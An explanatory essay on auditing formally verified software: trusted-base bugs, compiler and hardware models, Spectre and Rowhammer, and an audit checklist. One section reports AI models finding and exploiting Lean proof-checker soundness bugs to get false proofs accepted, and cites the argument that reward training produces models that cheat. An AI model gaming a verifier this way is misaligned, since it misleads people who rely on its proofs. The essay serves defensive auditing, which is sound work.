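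The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code connecting the proved program to the operating system, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. In one system, a repeated network message could make the stored data inconsistent, because the proof assumed that messages never arrive twice. A bug in the tools could make a program count as verified even though the verifier had not finished. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered. They then wrote a test kit for the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

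In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point.

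"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports bugs in an early stage of CompCert, the verified compiler, that had no proof at the time. CompCert could also produce an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the PowerPC processor leaves only 16 bits for that number, so it can't go below −32,768. CompCert's mathematical description of the processor omitted this limit. After the developers fixed these problems, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no more wrong code, and none of the testing found a failure in the stages with proofs.

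This is good evidence that proofs work where people apply them. It also helps an auditor decide what to test. Testing the proved code again is probably a waste of time, but the connecting code, the parsers and the runtime deserve more testing than they would get in an ordinary product, because people are less likely to check software that is called "verified".

### From source code to processor

The proof may cover source code, a translation of it, or the machine code that the computer runs. The auditor has to find out which, and what connects that version to the product.

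*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* states that AI output can't compromise soundness, because Lean checks every proof. The check covers the proof, which is about a Lean translation of the Rust code. If the translator gets a Rust operation wrong, the proof is still valid but the product may be faulty. SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses to protect privacy by adding random noise to data, relies on translation in the other direction. According to Lean's overview of such projects, a special translator turns the Lean code into the program Amazon runs, so customers have to trust that translator instead of Lean's compiler.

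There are three good answers to the auditor's question. The compiler may have its own proof, as CompCert does. Someone may have checked the compiler's output against the source, as the seL4 team did. Or the proof may start from the machine code, as AlphaProof Code's does. "We used a standard compiler" is acceptable for many purposes, but it puts that compiler in the trusted base. In every case, the auditor should rebuild the product from the verified source and compare the result with the file the supplier ships, because otherwise there is no evidence that the file came from that source.

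The hardware model sits below the machine code and describes mathematically what each instruction does. The auditor should ask where the model came from and whether anyone has tested it against real chips. A model that people copied from a manual can have gaps like the missing 16-bit limit. The model also has to cover the machine's other devices. A proof that assumes no other device writes to memory doesn't apply to a server full of graphics chips, because those chips write to memory too.

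### Attacks that the hardware model leaves out

Most hardware models describe only the values in registers and memory. They omit timing, speculative execution and occasional bit flips, all of which attackers exploit.

Timing leaks are the best understood. The usual defence is to ensure that secrets never affect which instructions run or which addresses the program reads, and HACL* includes a proof of this for its code. But an instruction can also take longer for some numbers than for others. In the 2024 *KyberSlash* attack, Bernstein and colleagues recovered secret keys from several implementations of a new encryption standard because the code divided a secret number by 3,329, and division takes a variable time on many processors. To rule out this attack, the model must list the instructions with variable timing, and the proof must show that secrets never reach them.

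*Speculative execution* is harder. While a processor waits for data from memory, it guesses which way the program will go and carries on. Suppose the agent may ask a service for entry n of a list, and the code reads:

```
if n < length(list):
    return table[list[n]]
```

The agent sends an n that is far too large. While the processor waits for the list's length, it predicts that the test will succeed, reads whatever lies in memory beyond the list, perhaps a secret value of 83, and fetches entry 83 of the table. When the length arrives, the processor discards the results, but entry 83 stays in the cache. If the agent shares the cache, it can time its own memory reads and work out that the number was 83. The program is functionally correct and, in the model, never reads past the end of the list. This attack, called Spectre, affected nearly every fast processor in use when researchers published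 it in January 2018.

Extending a proof to such attacks requires a model that includes the wrongly guessed instructions and what each one leaves behind. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues proposed a way to specify this in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2021). The processor guarantees that an attacker can observe only certain things, such as the memory addresses a program reads, and the programmer proves that those things don't depend on secrets. As with confidentiality, the proof compares pairs of runs, and it has to consider both outcomes of every test the processor might guess wrongly. The larger obstacle is checking the processor's guarantee, because manufacturers keep their designs secret, so outsiders can test whether a chip meets it but can't prove it.

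Memory faults break a more basic assumption, that memory holds what the program last wrote there. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues repeatedly read the same rows of memory until bits changed in neighbouring rows. This worked on 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. If the gate stores "refuse" as 0 and "grant" as 1, one changed bit turns a refusal into permission.

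A designer can store "grant" as 11111111 and "refuse" as 00000000, and treat every other pattern as a refusal. An attacker then has to change all eight bits. The theorem becomes "with at most seven changed bits in this byte, a refusal never becomes a grant", which is easy to prove. But the attacker can instead change the list of permitted folders or the program itself. A proof for the whole core would need a limit on how many bits can change anywhere, and that limit can only come from measuring the memory. For most operators, using error-correcting memory and running the agent and the payroll on separate machines will give more protection than a longer proof.

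### Who checks the proof checker

All this assumes that the proof checker is correct. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that Lean translates every finished proof into a minimal language, and the proof checker examines only that translation. Other people can export the proof in the same language and run their own checker on it.

In the summer of 2026, AI models began to find flaws in proof checkers. On 22 July, the release notes of Lean (2026) reported a bug that could make the checker accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1.) The file had no unfinished steps, and both Lean's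 checker and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it.

De Moura explains how both failed in an account quoted at length in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When a definition contained a parameter that it never used, Lean's checker could drop the parameter before checking it, so nonsense there could go undetected. The older version of nanoda did check the parameter but had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week earlier. The false proof exploited both bugs by placing content built to get past the older nanoda in the part that Lean's checker never inspected. The current nanoda would have rejected the file. Kumar believed it was a coincidence that the false proof came so soon after the report about nanoda, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen that report.

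In August, Lean's developers fixed two more such bugs, which OpenAI's internal models had found ways to exploit. nanoda had accepted one of the false proofs. The developers also fixed a memory fault in the runtime, the same layer that failed in the zlib case, because somebody could have used it to make the official checker accept a false statement.

So a bug in one checker is more likely to have a counterpart in another than one might hope, because programmers read each other's code and overlook the same difficult cases. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the July bug because its developers had ported that part from the official checker. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found bugs of this kind in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle.

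A person writing an honest proof would almost never run into these bugs. The July exploits needed a program that passes specially made definitions straight to the checker. But developers often train AI models by rewarding them for proofs that the checker accepts, and *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager* argues that such training reliably produces models that cheat. De Moura said of the Collatz file, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted by Openwall, 2026). An auditor should therefore treat a proof from an AI agent as if an attacker might have written it.

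A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, so the auditor should export the proof and check the export in a separate process, on a machine that holds nothing valuable. Using several up-to-date checkers is better than using one, provided their developers worked independently. The Lean Kernel Arena compares dozens of checkers, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs and about 150 valid ones. A perfect score is some evidence that a checker avoids known mistakes, but the tests can't include bugs that nobody has found.

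Researchers can also prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) did this for parts of a Lean checker, and the work exposed a bug that could have let false proofs through. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* presents a verified checker for Rocq. The project also found that the official checker rejected some things it should accept, which is a safer kind of mistake. Even with these proofs, people have to trust a short list of logical rules, because by a theorem of Gödel's, a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency. They also have to trust the program and hardware that checked the proofs.

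### A check of 17 million lines

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the largest test of this method so far. It consists of 175,187 files. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people compiled all of it without errors within a day or so. The checks followed the order of an ordinary audit:

- The theorem: two independent tools confirmed that the statement was the one already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and not an easier one with the same name.
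- The axioms: Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- The build: an independent rebuild on a machine without a network connection reproduced the exported proof exactly, all 61.5 billion bytes of it, as ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports.
- The checkers: several accepted the export, including two, con-leche and con-ron, whose developers have proved that they can't accept a false proof, according to the joint statement quoted by Mint.

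The checking required modest computing. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the checker nanoda took about 28 minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its limit on calculation steps in five of the files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. The Collatz file makes this a little less reassuring than it sounds, but having two checkers with their own proofs strengthens the case considerably. Checking a proof of this length is evidently no longer a problem.

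The top-level statement was unusually easy to audit, though, because mathematicians had written it into Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed, and it relies on definitions that many people use. The Riemann Hypothesis is also pure mathematics, so its proof doesn't depend on a model of how a processor runs code. The theorems about Signal's code depend on about 26,000 trusted lines, most of which had no such history of use, and running more proof checkers can't show whether those lines describe the right thing.

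### Can anyone prove a program in the world correct?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis questioned program verification as a whole. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to students, found other proofs and used the result without running into trouble, not just because a proof exists. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that nobody reads them, so this process never starts. They also expected the specifications of real programs to be as long and untidy as the programs.

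Fetzer made an earlier version of Dickson's objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) and applied it to the computer itself. A proof can establish with certainty what a program does on an abstract machine, because people define that machine. But a claim about what a particular computer will do is a prediction about a physical object, and only experience can support it.

The first half of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument no longer holds up well. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. Mathematicians still want to understand it, and James Maynard, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*, distinguishes establishing a theorem from explaining why it is true. An operator who wants software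 to leave the payroll file alone can do without that explanation, at least until somebody changes the code. People do read, attack and rewrite the proof checkers, so a social process exists for them. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's point about specifications still holds, because few outsiders read the long specification of a single product.

Fetzer was right, and people who verify software mostly accept his point. They reply that a fault could be in any line of the program before the proof, but afterwards it must be in the specification, the hardware model or another part of the trusted base. People can list those parts, test them and watch for signs that one has failed. The studies of CompCert and the distributed systems support this reply, since the bugs were in those parts.

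A supplier's list of assumptions is never quite complete, because it contains only the ones somebody has noticed. Before 2018, hardly anyone who verified software had written down the assumption that instructions a processor runs on a wrong guess leave no trace. That assumption was built into the models because nobody had thought of the alternative. An operator therefore still needs backups, logs and a way to switch the agent off.

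### A checklist

1. State the top theorem in one sentence, with the program, its version and settings, the property and the permitted inputs.
2. Read the definitions it uses. Try to think of a harmful or useless program that would satisfy it.
3. List the assumptions and ask for one real situation that satisfies all of them.
4. List the axioms and search for unfinished steps. Read every addition, especially if an AI agent wrote the proof.
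5. Export the proof and run several current, separately written checkers on it, on an isolated machine.
6. List the code that runs without a proof, including parsers, connecting code and the runtime, and fuzz it.
7. Find out what links the proved version to the machine code. Rebuild the product and compare it with the one on sale.
8. Compare the hardware model with the actual machine, including its number of cores and the devices that can write to memory.
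9. Ask which attacks the model leaves out, such as timing, speculative execution and memory faults, and what else protects against them.
10. Find out who will repeat these steps when the code, the compiler or the hardware changes.
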